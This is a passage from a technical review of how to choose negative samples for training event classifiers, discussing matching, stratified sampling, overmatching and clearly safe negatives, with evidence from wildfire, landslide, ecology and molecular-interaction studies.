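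4. Decide whether one negative can serve several positives. With reuse, every positive gets its best match, but a few negatives may appear many times. Without reuse, positives that come late in the order get poorer matches, so the order should be random.

*SPOT*, a model that predicts which small molecules a transport protein carries, uses a variant. For each known protein-molecule pair, its developers created one to four negatives by pairing the protein with other molecules, drawn at random from those whose similarity to the true molecule was between 0.75 and 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. The upper limit excludes near-copies. When too few molecules fell in this range, the developers reduced the lower limit in steps of 0.2, which avoided discarding the positive but loosened the match.

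A close match also raises the risk of picking an unlabelled positive, a sample that counts as negative because the event occurred but was not recorded. *SPOT* reduced this risk by excluding every molecule that a similar protein is known to carry. It used similar molecules to make the task harder, not to remove a particular shortcut.

### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, the researcher divides the proxy's range into bins, counts the positives in each, and draws negatives at random from each bin in proportion to that count. The bins need to be narrow enough that positives and negatives in the same bin have similar proxy values, but wide enough to contain enough negatives. One reasonable choice is to set the boundaries so that each bin holds a similar number of positives.

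The number of negatives drawn from each bin must be proportional to the number of positives in that bin. Drawing the same number of negatives from every bin covers the whole range of the proxy but does not match the distribution of the positives. The table continues the worked example and splits the cases more than a kilometre from a road into two bins. The last row gives the AUC of a rule that uses only the bin and gives higher scores to places nearer a road.

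| Distance to road | Positives | Random negatives | Even draw | Proportional draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 km | 800 | 200 | 333 | 800 |
| 1 to 5 km | 150 | 300 | 333 | 150 |
| Over 5 km | 50 | 500 | 334 | 50 |
| AUC from the bin alone | – | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The even draw removes only part of the shortcut. In other data, it could create one if the random negatives already resembled the positives.

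*CanadaFireSat* samples non-fires in each province uniformly across values of the Fire Weather Index, which rates how far the weather favours fire. The sample is meant to represent conditions across Canada, which is a sensible aim but a different one from matching negatives to positives. Because fire weather varies from year to year, the mix of negatives varied too, and the models' performance changed with it. The paper therefore adds a harder test set in which ignition distinguishes the fires from the non-fires.

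Restricting the pool of negatives is also weaker than matching them to the positives. *Operational evaluation of data-driven forest fire forecasting models* takes its no-fire samples only from land that can burn and only from the period between the first and last fire of each year. This rules out lakes and winter days, but the fires may still peak in one month while the no-fire samples are spread over the whole season. The no-fire samples also come only from dates without a fire anywhere in the region, so no date contributes to both classes, and a model can separate them using any feature that identifies the day.

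Some bins will hold too few candidates. Suppose the pool for the worked example contains only 2,000 non-events, and 400 of them are within a kilometre of a road, where a full match needs 800. The simplest solution is to halve the draw in every bin, to 400, 75 and 25. This leaves 500 negatives for 1,000 positives, but both classes have the same proportions across bins, and the unequal class sizes only add a constant to every score. Researchers can also merge neighbouring bins, reuse negatives or drop some positives.

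Filling a shortage of matched negatives with random ones undoes the match. *PyKEEN-NSX* (2026), a software package for sampling negatives in knowledge graphs (databases of facts that link one entity to another), counts how often a restricted pool is too small before any training. On one dataset, a strategy could not supply the desired forty negatives for 99% of the facts, so it mostly fell back on random ones. The resulting model scored 0.674, about the same as the 0.686 from purely random sampling. The strategy looked harmless because the researchers had hardly applied it. Another strategy ran short for only 16% of the facts, and its model scored 0.370, which shows that restricting the negatives can make a model much worse.

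In *Beyond Defensive Reporting*, Goldar, Sandve and Jullum (2026) use a form of stratified subsampling on tabular event data to avoid shortcut learning. They trained boosted trees to find insurance claims that a Norwegian insurer later reported for suspected money laundering. The dataset covers 2020 to 2025 and has 148 such claims, 3,382 others that the insurer investigated for fraud, and about 2.5 million legitimate ones. The number of investigations rose and fell over time, perhaps with staffing or regulatory pressure. A model could therefore learn which features are typical of periods with many investigations and treat every claim from those periods as suspicious.

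To prevent this, Goldar and colleagues discarded legitimate claims from periods with few investigations until the dates of the two classes roughly matched. They did this before splitting the data, so the matching affects both the training and test sets. They repeated the random selection four times to check that the results did not depend on which claims they kept. The best model found nearly two thirds of the laundering cases among the 2–6% of claims it ranked highest. This is a useful result on matched data, but it does not show how much the matching contributed.

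### Checking the match

Researchers should check the result, since a large maximum distance or wide bins can leave the classes unbalanced. One common check is the standardised mean difference, which divides the gap between the class means of the proxy by its typical spread:

d = (m₁ − m₀) / √((v₁ + v₀) / 2)

Here m₁ and v₁ are the mean and variance of the proxy among the positives, and m₀ and v₀ are those among the negatives. For s in the worked example, the means are 0.8 and 0.2, both variances are 0.16, and d is 1.5. A common rule of thumb is to accept a match when d is between −0.1 and 0.1.

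The standardised mean difference compares only averages. If all positives lay 2 km from a road, and half the negatives lay at the roadside and half 4 km away, d would be zero, yet a decision tree could separate the classes perfectly. A stricter check is to train a classifier on the proxy alone and measure its AUC on held-out data. The classifier has to be flexible, because ranking cases by distance would also give an AUC of 0.5 in this example. After a good match, even a flexible classifier should have an AUC near 0.5. With 500 samples in each class, the AUC varies by about ±0.02 by chance, so a value of 0.51 is no cause for concern.

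When location is the proxy, some researchers compare spatial patterns instead. In *From Background to Benchmark*, Bonakdari, Zaji and colleagues (2026) selected one non-fire for each wildfire in Quebec that had escaped initial suppression. They tried six ways of building the pool of candidates and five ways of choosing from it. Their final method excludes candidates in a zone around each fire, favours certain distances beyond that zone, and reproduces how tightly the fires cluster. They checked the match with Ripley's K-function, which counts how many other points lie within a given distance of each point, and could not distinguish the two patterns statistically. But the K-function measures only clustering, and two patterns can cluster equally tightly in different places, in which case the coordinates alone would still separate the classes.

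### Why the proxy drops out

The density ratio from the first section explains what matching does to the classifier. Let s be the proxy and z all the other features. Each density is the product of how common a value of s is and how common z is among cases with that value, so the ratio splits into two terms:

log [p(s, z) / q(s, z)] = log [p(s) / q(s)] + log [p(z | s) / q(z | s)]

The first term is what the classifier gains from the proxy alone, and the second is what the other features add once the proxy is known. Matching replaces the distribution of negatives, q, with q*, where q*(s) = p(s), so the first term becomes log 1, or zero. If the researcher chooses negatives at random from the candidates with a given value of s, then q*(z | s) = q(z | s), and the second term does not change. The best classifier for matched data therefore uses only the second term and the constant for class sizes.

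The second term can still vary with s. In the crash study, positives and negatives come from the same stretches of road, so features such as the number of lanes should barely distinguish the classes on their own. Adding road features to the traffic data still raised the AUC of both matched models, possibly because the same drop in speed indicates a different crash risk on a two-lane road than on a six-lane one. Matching removes the proxy's own contribution but not its interactions with other features.

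Weighting each random negative by p(s)/q(s) would produce the same best classifier as subsampling, without discarding any data. But under the max-margin analysis, weights make no difference to a model that can fit every training sample, which is one argument for subsampling.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Temporal Link Predictor Is Blind to Who Is Active*, prove the cancellation for models that predict interactions in a network, such as payments between accounts. The usual training negative, though called random, keeps the sender and time of a real interaction and replaces only the recipient. The terms for sender and time therefore cancel in the density ratio, so the best score contains nothing about how active the sender is. Zhang and colleagues add that the same happens to any factor the sampler holds fixed between a positive and its negatives.

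They also tested this on 13 datasets. They estimated each sender's activity separately and used validation data to choose the estimate's weight in the final score. When the validation negatives shared the sender with the positives, the best weight was zero in 123 of 130 runs. With two other kinds of negatives, whose senders could differ, it was above zero in 111 and 116 of the 130 runs. Activity was useful, but matching on the sender had hidden this. Matching is meant to hide a feature that is a real shortcut, but hiding an informative one is overmatching.

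### The worked example after matching

With random negatives, the classifier in the worked example relied on s, nearness to a road, and ignored z, dryness of the vegetation. Matching makes s as common among the negatives as among the positives, at 80%, and does not change how common z is in each class.

The term for s is now ln(0.8/0.8) when s is present and ln(0.2/0.2) when it is absent, both of which are zero. The term for z is still either 0.85 or −0.85.

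| s | z | Log-odds | Positives | Negatives | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | +0.85 | 560 | 240 | event |
| present | absent | −0.85 | 240 | 560 | no event |
| absent | present | +0.85 | 140 | 60 | event |
| absent | absent | −0.85 | 60 | 140 | no event |

The prediction follows z in every row. The classifier is right for 700 positives and 700 negatives, so its accuracy is 70%, down from 80%, and its AUC falls from 0.86 to 0.70. It scores lower than the old classifier on random test data, but its accuracy stays at 70% where s is balanced, while the old classifier's drops to 50%.

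Matching also discards data. To get 1,000 negatives with 800 near a road, when only 20% of candidates are near one, the researcher needs a pool of 4,000 and discards 3,000. Matching within the original 1,000 random negatives would leave at most 250.

### Evidence from interaction networks

The clearest measurements come from biology, where researchers predict which genes, drugs or proteins interact. *Node-degree aware edge sampling mitigates inflated classification performance* (Cappelletti, Rekerle and colleagues, 2024) examines a network of 2,445 synthetic lethal interactions, pairs of genes where a cell can survive the loss of either gene but not of both. The proxy is a gene's degree, its number of known partners. The average degree is 2.8, but the twenty best-connected genes average 105.9, and 85% of the interactions involve at least one of these twenty. A random pair rarely includes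 any of them, so a classifier can do well by predicting an interaction whenever one of them appears.

Cappelletti and colleagues matched on degree without measuring distances or defining bins. To make each negative, they picked two existing links at random and joined the start of one to the end of the other, drawing again if the new pair was already a known link. A gene with a hundred links is then a hundred times as likely to appear in a negative as a gene with one, much as it is among the positives.

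The method Walklets SkipGram had a Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, of 0.49 with uniform negatives and 0.26 with degree-matched ones. On a second network, which links drugs to proteins, its score fell from 0.90 to 0.17. HOPE, a matrix-based method, scored about the same with both kinds of negatives on the gene data.

Cappelletti and colleagues attribute these differences to the test data, not to training. The lower scores therefore show that much of the apparent skill was recognising well-connected nodes, but they are not evidence that training on matched negatives produces a better model. Which score is more relevant depends on the use. The matched score is closer to the task of a biologist looking for new partners of a well-studied gene, because all the candidates involve that gene. Cappelletti and colleagues also warn that negatives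 can be too similar to the positives, which makes a model look worse than it is.

*Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction* (Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri, 2026) matched both the test data and the training data, explicitly to prevent shortcut learning. Its proxy is the degree ratio, the share of positives among the labelled pairs that contain a given drug or protein. If a drug appears only in positive pairs during training, a model can predict a positive for any pair with that drug, regardless of the protein.

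Their algorithm is designed to give every drug and every protein as many negatives as positives. It starts with all the positives and adds negatives one at a time, favouring pairs in which the drug and protein still have more positives than negatives. Once the classes are the same size, it randomly adds or removes one positive and one negative together. It keeps changes that improve the balance without shrinking the dataset too much, and occasionally accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum.

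The problem was not visible on ordinary test sets, which had equal numbers of positives and randomly chosen negatives. On these, rules that used only the degree ratio performed about as well as MIDTI, an advanced model for predicting which proteins a drug acts on. Some of these rules used only information about the protein, not the drug. On the balanced test sets, where negatives were matched to positives, the rules' performance fell close to chance, as it should if the matching worked, and MIDTI's dropped towards the same level.

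Ahmadian and colleagues generated many balanced subsets and trained the network on a different one in each pass through the data. Their model, UnbiasNet, had the best results on the balanced tests and stayed competitive on the ordinary ones. The benefit required both matching and enough variety among the matched negatives. Training on a single balanced subset worked less well and lowered performance on ordinary tests, probably because it discards so many negatives. Training on many unbalanced subsets brought only a small gain.

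In a task that pairs viruses with the bacteria they infect, the ordinary network relied mostly on features of the virus. UnbiasNet's training led it to use features of both and give more weight to bacterial surface structures, which viruses are known to attach to. This suggests that it learned more of the biology. However, the main gains appear on tests balanced by the same algorithm as the training data. Ahmadian and colleagues recommend using balanced tests alongside ordinary ones, because a protein's tendency to bind many drugs can be real.

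### Evidence from species records

Ecologists can test species models independently of the matching by evaluating them on surveys that recorded both presence and absence. For training negatives, they often use target-group background points, which match the sightings on search effort. Phillips and colleagues proposed this correction in 2009 for Maxent, a standard species model, according to *Applying the Maximum Entropy Principle to Neural Networks Enhances Multi-Species Distribution Models* (Ryckewaert, Marcos and colleagues, 2025). The correction should work when observers report the other species in the target group alongside the one of interest.

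Ryckewaert and colleagues built a neural version of Maxent with target-group points and trained it on sightings from six regions, including Switzerland, New Zealand and part of Australia. When tested on independent surveys, it did better than Maxent and other leading models in all six regions, especially where search effort was uneven, as we would expect if target-group points correct for uneven effort. But the network also learns its features from many species at once, so the overall gain can't be attributed to the negatives alone.

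*On the selection and effectiveness of pseudo-absences for species distribution modeling* (Zbinden, van Tiel and colleagues, 2024) used the same six regions and trained on target-group and random points together. Target-group points leave out places nobody visits, so training on them alone may give a model little information about large parts of the map. Zbinden and colleagues gave each kind of point its own weight in the loss and chose the weights by testing on held-out blocks of territory. On the independent surveys, their method outperformed competing ways of training neural networks. The approach tunes the degree of matching for each dataset, since the bias in the sightings differs from region to region.

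*SAGE* also tests on independent data, from 53,336 vegetation plots around the world. It found that neural networks beat simpler models for rarely recorded plants only after the training data had been corrected for sampling bias. The corrections included merging sightings within the same square kilometre, which cut 89.8 million records to 57.1 million. Because the corrections changed the records themselves and not just the choice of negatives, this result supports matching only indirectly. It does show that bias in where people look can hide a model's real ability.

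### Evidence from wildfire ignitions

*Predictive Understanding of Wildfire Ignitions Across the Western United States* (Pourmohamad, Abatzoglou and colleagues, 2026) compared two training sets for boosted-tree models with 29 inputs. The positives were recorded ignitions from 2000 to 2018. In the first training set, all the negatives were spread evenly over a 4 km grid, on nine dates a year. The second added two kinds of negatives that resemble the fires: the exact locations of past fires on other dates, and random points within 4 km of past fires on the dates they occurred.

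Both models were then tested on matched absences that neither had trained on. For the models of all fire causes combined, the table gives the percentage of these absences that each correctly classified as non-fires.

| Test absences | Trained on even absences | Trained with matched absences added |
|---|---|---|
| Same place, other date | 76.0% | 96.2% |
| Same date, within 4 km | 66.6% | 96.2% |
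| Same date, within 15 km | 67.7% | 96.2% |

A model could also get more absences right just by predicting fewer fires. That explains little of the gain in the training years, because the share of held-out fires detected fell only from 83.0% to 80.7%. Detection fell further on fires from 2019, a year outside the training data, from 83.3% to 73.9%. For 2020, when the pandemic changed people's behaviour, both models detected less than a quarter of the fires.

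On the maps for 5 September 2019, when 323 fires started, the first model gave a high probability of fire to the entire western United States. It detected nearly all the fires but was useless for deciding where to send crews. The model with matched absences distinguished foothills and roadsides from irrigated farmland. Separate versions for human-caused and natural fires still detected 82% and 93% of those fires, respectively.

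Matching covers only part of the training data, since about five sixths of the sampled absences came from the even grid. The model could therefore still use season as a clue, and the day of the year was among its most influential inputs. Its high scores on matched absences are also somewhat surprising, because two points within 4 km of each other on the same day have nearly the same weather, and the model has no data on lightning strikes. For natural fires, it still classified 98% of these absences correctly while detecting 83% of the fires. Terrain and vegetation may account for this. But the researchers took the fires' attributes from an existing dataset and compiled the absences' attributes themselves, so a leftover difference in processing could also have helped.

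### Comparisons between sampling methods

To find out which way of choosing negatives works best, researchers would have to train the same model on random, similarity-based and stratified negatives and test each version on the same independent data. The work on *DUET*, a model that predicts which protein fragments a T-cell receptor recognises, compared a similar set of methods: random negatives, negatives in which each fragment appears in proportion to its frequency, and negatives with similar receptors. The second method resembles stratified sampling with one bin per fragment.

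On one database, *DUET* scored 0.894 with random negatives, 0.707 with frequency-weighted ones and 0.761 with similar receptors, where 1 is perfect. The order was the same for an older model, NetTCR-2.0, which scored 0.876, 0.656 and 0.718. On another database, every score stayed above 0.91, so how much random negatives inflate a model's score depends heavily on the dataset. These figures do not show which negatives are best for training, because harder negatives also make the test harder. *DUET* describes the result in terms of difficulty and does not mention shortcuts.

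*NovelHTI*, which predicts the proteins that medicinal herbs act on, makes the same kind of comparison. It uses three types of negatives, which are random proteins, proteins with a similar number of known links, and proteins from the same biological pathway as the true target. With the pathway negatives, the older model TransR fell to an AUC of about 0.54, while *NovelHTI* stayed above 0.83. However, sharing a pathway with a true target is probably real evidence that a herb acts on a protein, so part of TransR's fall may be due to overmatching rather than the loss of a shortcut.

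*MGPT*, a model for drug discovery, performed about equally well whether it was pretrained with random negatives, negatives from other communities in the network, or negatives chosen by degree. But its degree-based method takes negatives from other degree levels, or from distant nodes at the same level. In most cases this makes the negatives less like the positives, so the result provides little evidence about matching.

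## The case for representative or clearly safe negatives

Matched negatives resemble past events, so they represent only some of the cases a model has to reject in use. Some researchers therefore prefer negatives that follow the natural mix of non-events. Others point out that a site similar to a known landslide site may have had an unrecorded landslide, so they choose negatives that are clearly safe.

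### Negatives that follow the natural distribution

The best argument for the natural mix is based on the density ratio. If the training negatives have the same density as real non-events, the classifier's log-odds differ from the true log-odds of an event only by a constant. Researchers can correct for it if they know how common the event is. With matched negatives, they would also have to add back the proxy's term. Matching can also leave gaps in the training data, as target-group points do in places nobody visits, and the model's predictions there depend on how it extrapolates.

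The US Geological Survey has tested a version of this view on hydrothermal systems, underground bodies of hot water that can supply power stations. The earlier Nevada Machine Learning Project had divided part of the Great Basin in the western United States into about 1.7 million cells, each 250 metres across, of which 83 contained a known system. For negatives, the project's experts picked 62 cells that they were confident had no hydrothermal resource.

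Caraccioli, Mordensky and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Let Negatives Hold You Back*, replaced these 62 cells with random ones from outside the areas that experts had marked as having favourable geological structures, because hydrothermal systems are very unlikely outside those areas. One training set had 62 random negatives. Another followed the natural ratio, which they estimated at about 5,100 negatives per positive by assuming that explorers have found a quarter of the region's systems. (The counts they report for the training sets are about four times higher than this.) They trained logistic regression and XGBoost on each set, using ten mapped features such as elevation, heat flow and strain rate (the speed at which the Earth's crust deforms).

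Changing 62 negatives changed what the models learned. With the experts' negatives, strain rate was the most important input, and the maps rated the west of the region more favourable than the east. With random negatives, elevation was the most important input, and the maps favoured valley floors over mountain ranges. Adding more random negatives to reach the natural ratio then changed the maps little, as expected from the density ratio when the extra negatives come from the same distribution.

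The experts' negatives were also unusual cells. For five of the ten features, including strain rate and heat flow, ordinary cells had values between those of the known systems and the experts' negatives. A training set made up of the two extremes contains few examples of the cells in between, which cover most of the map.

XGBoost had higher standard test scores when trained with the experts' negatives than with 62 random negatives. It correctly classified about 16 of 18 test positives and 8 of 13 test negatives with the experts' negatives, compared with 15 of 18 and 5 of 13 with the random ones. Each model was tested on the same kind of negatives it was trained on, so the lower score may only mean that random cells are harder to tell from hydrothermal sites.

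Caraccioli and colleagues instead compared how highly each map ranked the 83 known systems among all the cells. XGBoost at the natural ratio did best, and the Nevada project's own neural network came second. This is weak evidence for the natural ratio, because the final models had trained on all 83 systems and could do well by memorising them. XGBoost probably did so to some extent, since at the natural ratio it recognised about 36 of 67 training positives but only about 1 of 18 test positives. In *Preventing overfitting when using tree-based methods for mapping hydrothermal favorability*, Mordensky, Burns and colleagues (2025) later found that XGBoost overfits more than ExtraTrees, a similar method, when mapping the Great Basin.

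The hydrothermal study shows convincingly that hand-picked negatives can distort a map, but not that the natural ratio gives better predictions for undiscovered systems. Its random negatives were not fully representative, since they excluded land with favourable structures. All the maps still favoured the west to some degree. Caraccioli and colleagues think this is partly because most known systems are in the west, so the models associate western conditions in general with hot water. Matching negatives on longitude would have removed that association, but perhaps also some real geological information.

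Another drawback of the natural mix is that it usually contains many cases that any model can reject. In *The Challenge of “Trivial Areas” in Statistical Landslide Susceptibility Modelling*, Steger, Glade and colleagues (2017) fitted logistic regression models with and without a large share of these easy cases, mostly flat ground. Including them changed the relationships the models learned and could raise the AUC, even for a model that made no geological sense.

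### Negatives that are clearly safe

Some researchers prefer clearly safe negatives because negatives that closely match the positives are more likely to be unlabelled positives. A slope missing from a landslide inventory may have slid without being recorded, or may be about to slide. In either case, a model trained on it as a negative learns to classify dangerous terrain as safe.

The simplest precaution is a buffer, a zone around each recorded event that supplies no negatives. *Geographically Weighted Random Forest Considering Spatial Heterogeneity for Landslide Susceptibility Assessment* used a 500-metre buffer around 445 landslides, to avoid unstable slopes next to a landslide and to make neighbouring samples less similar. In *Interpretability of Statistical, Machine Learning, and Deep Learning Models*, which covers China's Three Gorges Reservoir Area, Chen and Fan (2024) generated about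 four candidate points per landslide and required each to be at least 3 km from the nearest landslide, citing spatial independence. This left 11,000 negatives for 10,819 landslides.

Wildfire researchers use similar distances. *Evaluating AlphaEarth Foundations Embeddings for Wildfire Susceptibility Mapping* also requires 3 km between fire and non-fire cells, so that the model does not receive contradictory labels for places with similar environments. It takes at most one negative from each 3 km square, which spreads the negatives across the state of Victoria. In the Cerrado, Pádua and colleagues applied a 3 km limit only to fires on the same day, so a place that burned in July could supply a negative in August. Their negatives also had to share the fires' season and types of land cover, so the design combines a safety margin with partial matching.

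A stricter approach is to estimate the risk everywhere and take negatives only where it is lowest. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergising Local Geo-Environmental Characteristics with Spatial Context for Enhancing Landslide Susceptibility Mapping*, did this for a mountainous part of Taiwan with 5,332 recorded landslides. They divided each of 15 factors, such as slope and distance to roads, into classes. For each class, they calculated the frequency ratio:

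frequency ratio = (share of the landslide area in the class) / (share of all land in the class)

A ratio above 1 means that landslides are more common in that class than in the region as a whole. Cheng and colleagues rescaled the ratios, gave more weight to factors whose classes differed more, and used the results to rate the whole area. They then drew 5,332 negatives at random from the zones with very low ratings, because a missing record does not confirm that a slope is stable.

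The risk estimate can also come from a physical model. *Evaluation of coseismic landslide susceptibility by combining Newmark model and XGBoost algorithm* estimates how far each slope would slide in an earthquake and takes negatives from the two zones with the smallest predicted movement. This makes the choice of negatives less dependent on gaps in the landslide inventory.

Gu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of non-landslide sampling strategies on machine learning models*, used a method called positive-unlabelled bagging on 188 landslides in Qiaojia County, China. The method treats land without a recorded landslide as unlabelled, not as negative:

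1. Combine the recorded landslides with an equal number of random unlabelled cells, which serve as provisional negatives.
2. Train a decision tree on this sample.
3. Use the tree to score the unlabelled cells that were not in the sample.
4. Repeat with new random cells, average each cell's scores, and draw the final negatives from cells with low averages.

An unrecorded landslide may serve as a provisional negative in some rounds. In the other rounds, it should get a high score because it resembles the recorded landslides, which keeps it out of the final negatives.

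### How easy negatives raise the score

The drawback of these precautions is that clearly safe negatives are easy to recognise, so if they are also in the test set, the score rises without any improvement in the model. Suppose a finished map divides a region into four risk zones, with landslides and other land distributed as follows.

| Risk zone | Share of landslides | Share of other land |
|---|---|---|
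| Very low | 5% | 50% |
| Low | 15% | 25% |
| Moderate | 30% | 15% |
| High | 50% | 10% |

The same map has an AUC of 0.83 when the test negatives are a random sample of the other land, 0.94 when they come only from the two lowest zones, and 0.98 when they come only from the lowest zone.

Cheng and colleagues drew all their negatives from very-low-risk zones and only then split the data into training and validation sets. Their networks received the same 15 factors that had determined the zones. A rule that labels every cell in those zones as safe would therefore get all the validation negatives right, and would miss only the landslides inside the zones. The best AUC, 0.947, partly measures how well a network can reproduce the frequency-ratio map. Comparing network designs on these data, which was the purpose of the work, is still reasonable, but a planner cannot learn from the AUC how well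 the networks separate moderate-risk slopes from high-risk ones.

A buffer that keeps negatives at least 3 km from known positives also means that any sample within 3 km of a known positive must be a positive. The Victorian wildfire researchers split their samples at random, so many test fires probably had training fires nearby. A model could then do well by learning which locations are near training fires, since features such as rainfall vary smoothly and partly reveal where a cell is. An independent test requires distance between the training and test data, which the buffer does not provide.

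The argument about contradictory labels is also doubtful. If two places have the same features and only one burned, the right prediction for both is an intermediate probability. Removing the unburned one makes the labels more consistent but makes the model overconfident.

Gu and colleagues found that a model can validate well and still produce a poor map. Besides positive-unlabelled bagging, they tried a buffer and K-means clustering, which sorts cells into groups with similar features. They drew the K-means negatives from the group with the fewest landslides, and these were so alike that they represented only part of the safe land. Models trained on them validated well but did poorly when the researchers checked the distribution of landslides across the zones of the finished maps.

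Positive-unlabelled bagging did best overall, with an AUC of up to 0.897, and sampling outside a buffer did worst. Gu and colleagues think that land outside a buffer may still contain old or potential landslides. But each method also supplied its own 56 test negatives. Random land outside a buffer includes steep, landslide-prone slopes, while bagging removes most of these from both the training and test negatives. Some of the difference in AUC would therefore appear even if all the models were equally good. The best model placed 82% of recorded landslides in the two highest risk zones. This share does not depend on the test negatives, but rating more land as high risk can raise it.

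The same problem affects the interpretation of *Enhancing landslide disaster prediction by evaluating non landslide area sampling*, which compares two ways of choosing negatives in India's Spiti Valley: Buffer Zone Safe Points and Slope Buffer Safe Points. The second, judging by its name, adds a condition on slope. With the second method, the AUC rose from 0.91 to 0.97 for XGBoost, from 0.89 to 0.97 for random forests, and from 0.87 to 0.94 for k-nearest neighbours.

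It is unclear from the published summary whether the test negatives changed along with the training negatives. If they did, an easier test could explain the whole gain. In the four-zone example, the AUC rises by more than that gain with no change to the map. Three quite different methods gained similar amounts, which is consistent with an easier test, but better training data could also have helped all three.

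The summary also reports more dependable results on the landslide density index, which compares each risk zone's share of the landslides with its share of the land. The index doesn't use negatives, so this result is some evidence that the maps improved. Settling the question would require scoring both sets of models on the same test negatives, as Pourmohamad and colleagues did for wildfire ignitions. Until then, the rise from 0.91 to 0.97 is not good evidence that safer negatives make a better model.

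### How common unlabelled positives are

The case for safe negatives depends on how many random negatives are really unrecorded events. For rare events, very few are. If explorers have found a quarter of the hydrothermal systems in the Nevada study area, about 250 remain among 1.7 million cells. The chance that any of 62 random negatives contains an undiscovered system is then below 1%. Even if all 250 lay in the most favourable 1% of cells, only about one in 70 negatives from those cells would be mislabelled, so close matching would do little harm here.

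After a major earthquake, the risk that a cell without a recorded landslide actually had one is much greater. *Occupancy Modelling of Biased Landslide Inventories* uses near-complete inventories of earthquakes in Japan, Nepal and Haiti, where landslides affected 10–16% of the cells in the mapped areas. It simulates news reports, agency records and partial satellite surveys, which together recorded 18–41% of the landslide cells. At those rates, about 6–14% of the cells without a record would be real landslides. For Nepal, three real inventories together recorded 64% of the landslide cells, so a random negative chosen from the cells missing from all three would be a landslide about 4% of the time.

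Even that many mislabelled negatives need not spoil the ranking. Let r be the density ratio p(x)/q(x) with correct labels, and suppose that a share ε of the negatives are unlabelled positives with the same mix of features as the recorded ones. The density of the negatives becomes (1 − ε)q + εp, and the ratio the classifier learns is:

r′ = r / (1 − ε + εr)

r′ always rises with r, so the best classifier still ranks cases in the same order. Its scores are compressed, because r′ cannot exceed 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, a ratio of 10 becomes 5.3 and a ratio of 100 becomes 9.2. In a small training set, mislabelled cases also add noise, and a model flexible enough to fit every sample may memorise the wrong labels.

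The ranking does get worse if the unrecorded events differ from the recorded ones. In the earthquake simulations, news outlets and agencies were less likely to report landslides farther from roads, although the real landslides were more common there. A standard model trained on these biased records rated remote terrain far too low. On the Japanese and Nepalese data, the predicted ratio of the landslide rate in the most remote quarter of the land to the rate in the quarter nearest to roads was typically only 6–17% of the true ratio. For Nepal, the model's AUC against the complete inventory was 0.685, compared with 0.857 for a model trained on that inventory.

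Choosing safer negatives would not fix this, because the remote landslides are also missing from the positives. *Occupancy Modelling of Biased Landslide Inventories* makes this objection to positive-unlabelled methods, which deal with uncertain negatives but not with positives that go unreported in particular places. One of the two other remedies it tests gives the model the distance to roads during training, then sets that distance to its average value everywhere when drawing the map. This raised the AUC to between 0.81 and 0.82 on the Nepalese data but lowered it slightly on the Japanese data.

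The other remedy estimates separately where landslides occur and where people record them. It needs at least two inventories and a small, completely mapped area. It reduced the road bias in 24 of 25 simulated comparisons with the standard model. It did not help meaningfully on the real Nepalese inventories, because their main bias was towards steep slopes, not roads. One inventory included 56% of the landslides on steep slopes but only 28% of those on gentle ones.

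Real records can also be strongly biased towards roads. In *Spatial machine learning modelling*, Rüther, Haualand and colleagues describe the landslides that a storm triggered in southern Norway in August 2023. The national crowd-sourced database listed 263. When researchers systematically compared satellite images from before and after the storm, they found 648. In the database, 61.6% of the landslides were within 50 metres of a road, against 25.9% in the systematic survey. If the survey found every landslide in the database, these figures imply that the database held about 162 of the 168 landslides near roads but only about 101 of the 480 elsewhere.

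This weakens the case for buffers. If most recorded landslides are near roads, excluding the land around those landslides pushes the negatives into remote terrain, where most of the unrecorded landslides are. A frequency-ratio map that includes distance to roads would have the same flaw, because it would rate remote land as safer than it is. (Cheng and colleagues' inventory came from satellite images, so it may not have had a strong road bias.) Matching on distance to roads instead draws more negatives from places where people would probably have noticed a landslide. Matching on terrain therefore makes unlabelled positives more likely, while matching on how closely people have looked makes them less likely.

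With a good survey, researchers can use negatives that resemble the positives at much lower risk. Rüther and colleagues had systematic records of the Norwegian storm, so they chose 571 control points that were similar to their 571 landslide points in elevation, slope and relative rainfall. They avoided taking only the most similar point for each landslide, because that point would tend to be physically close to the landslide.

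Ecologists face the same problem on a larger scale. According to *SAGE*, fewer than 7% of the world's 5 km grid cells contain any species record, so an empty cell usually means nobody surveyed it. The benchmark's test plots have complete species lists, so a plant missing from a list is much more likely to be truly absent, whether the plot is an easy case or a hard one.

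## Is the matched feature a shortcut or real information?

Matching prevents a classifier from using the proxy on its own to separate positives from negatives. Many proxies also affect the event, so the signal that researchers remove as noise can be real information. For example, dry weather separates fires from random non-fires because dry vegetation burns more easily. If the negatives are as dry as the fires, a classifier can no longer learn that dry weather raises the risk of fire.

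### Three causal cases

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the diagrams below, "fire" is the event and "record" is its entry in the dataset as a positive sample.

| Role of the proxy | Diagram | What matching removes |
|---|---|---|
| Affects only the sampling | nearness to a road → record ← fire | A shortcut |
| Causes the event | dry weather → fire → record | Real information |
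| Does both | nearness to a road → fire → record, and nearness to a road → record | The shortcut and the real information together |

If roads affect only whether people notice a fire, a complete survey would find fires equally common at every distance from a road. Matching on that distance then removes no information the classifier could use to predict fires. Dry weather, however, does raise the risk of fire. With complete records, the ratio p(s)/q(s) reflects how much the risk rises with dryness, and matching sets that ratio to 1 at every level of dryness, so the classifier can't learn this increase from the matched data.

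Nearness to a road is often both a shortcut and real information, because people start fires near roads and also notice them there. Suppose fires are twice as common per square kilometre near roads, and people are also twice as likely to record a fire there. Recorded fires are then four times as dense near roads. Full matching makes the negatives four times as dense there too, which removes both effects. Making the negatives only twice as dense would remove just the recording bias. But the researcher can measure only the factor of four from the fire records, and needs other evidence to divide it between the two causes.

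### Overmatching

Removing real information in this way is called overmatching. The term comes from epidemiology, where the usual worry is slightly different. There, matching on one feature can hide the effect of the exposure that researchers want to study.

Marsh, Hutton and Binks (2002), in *Removal of radiation dose response effects*, describe an example from British Nuclear Fuels. Earlier studies that followed workers over time had found a significant association between radiation exposure and death from leukaemia. A matched case-control study was meant to clarify this association, but overmatching obscured it.

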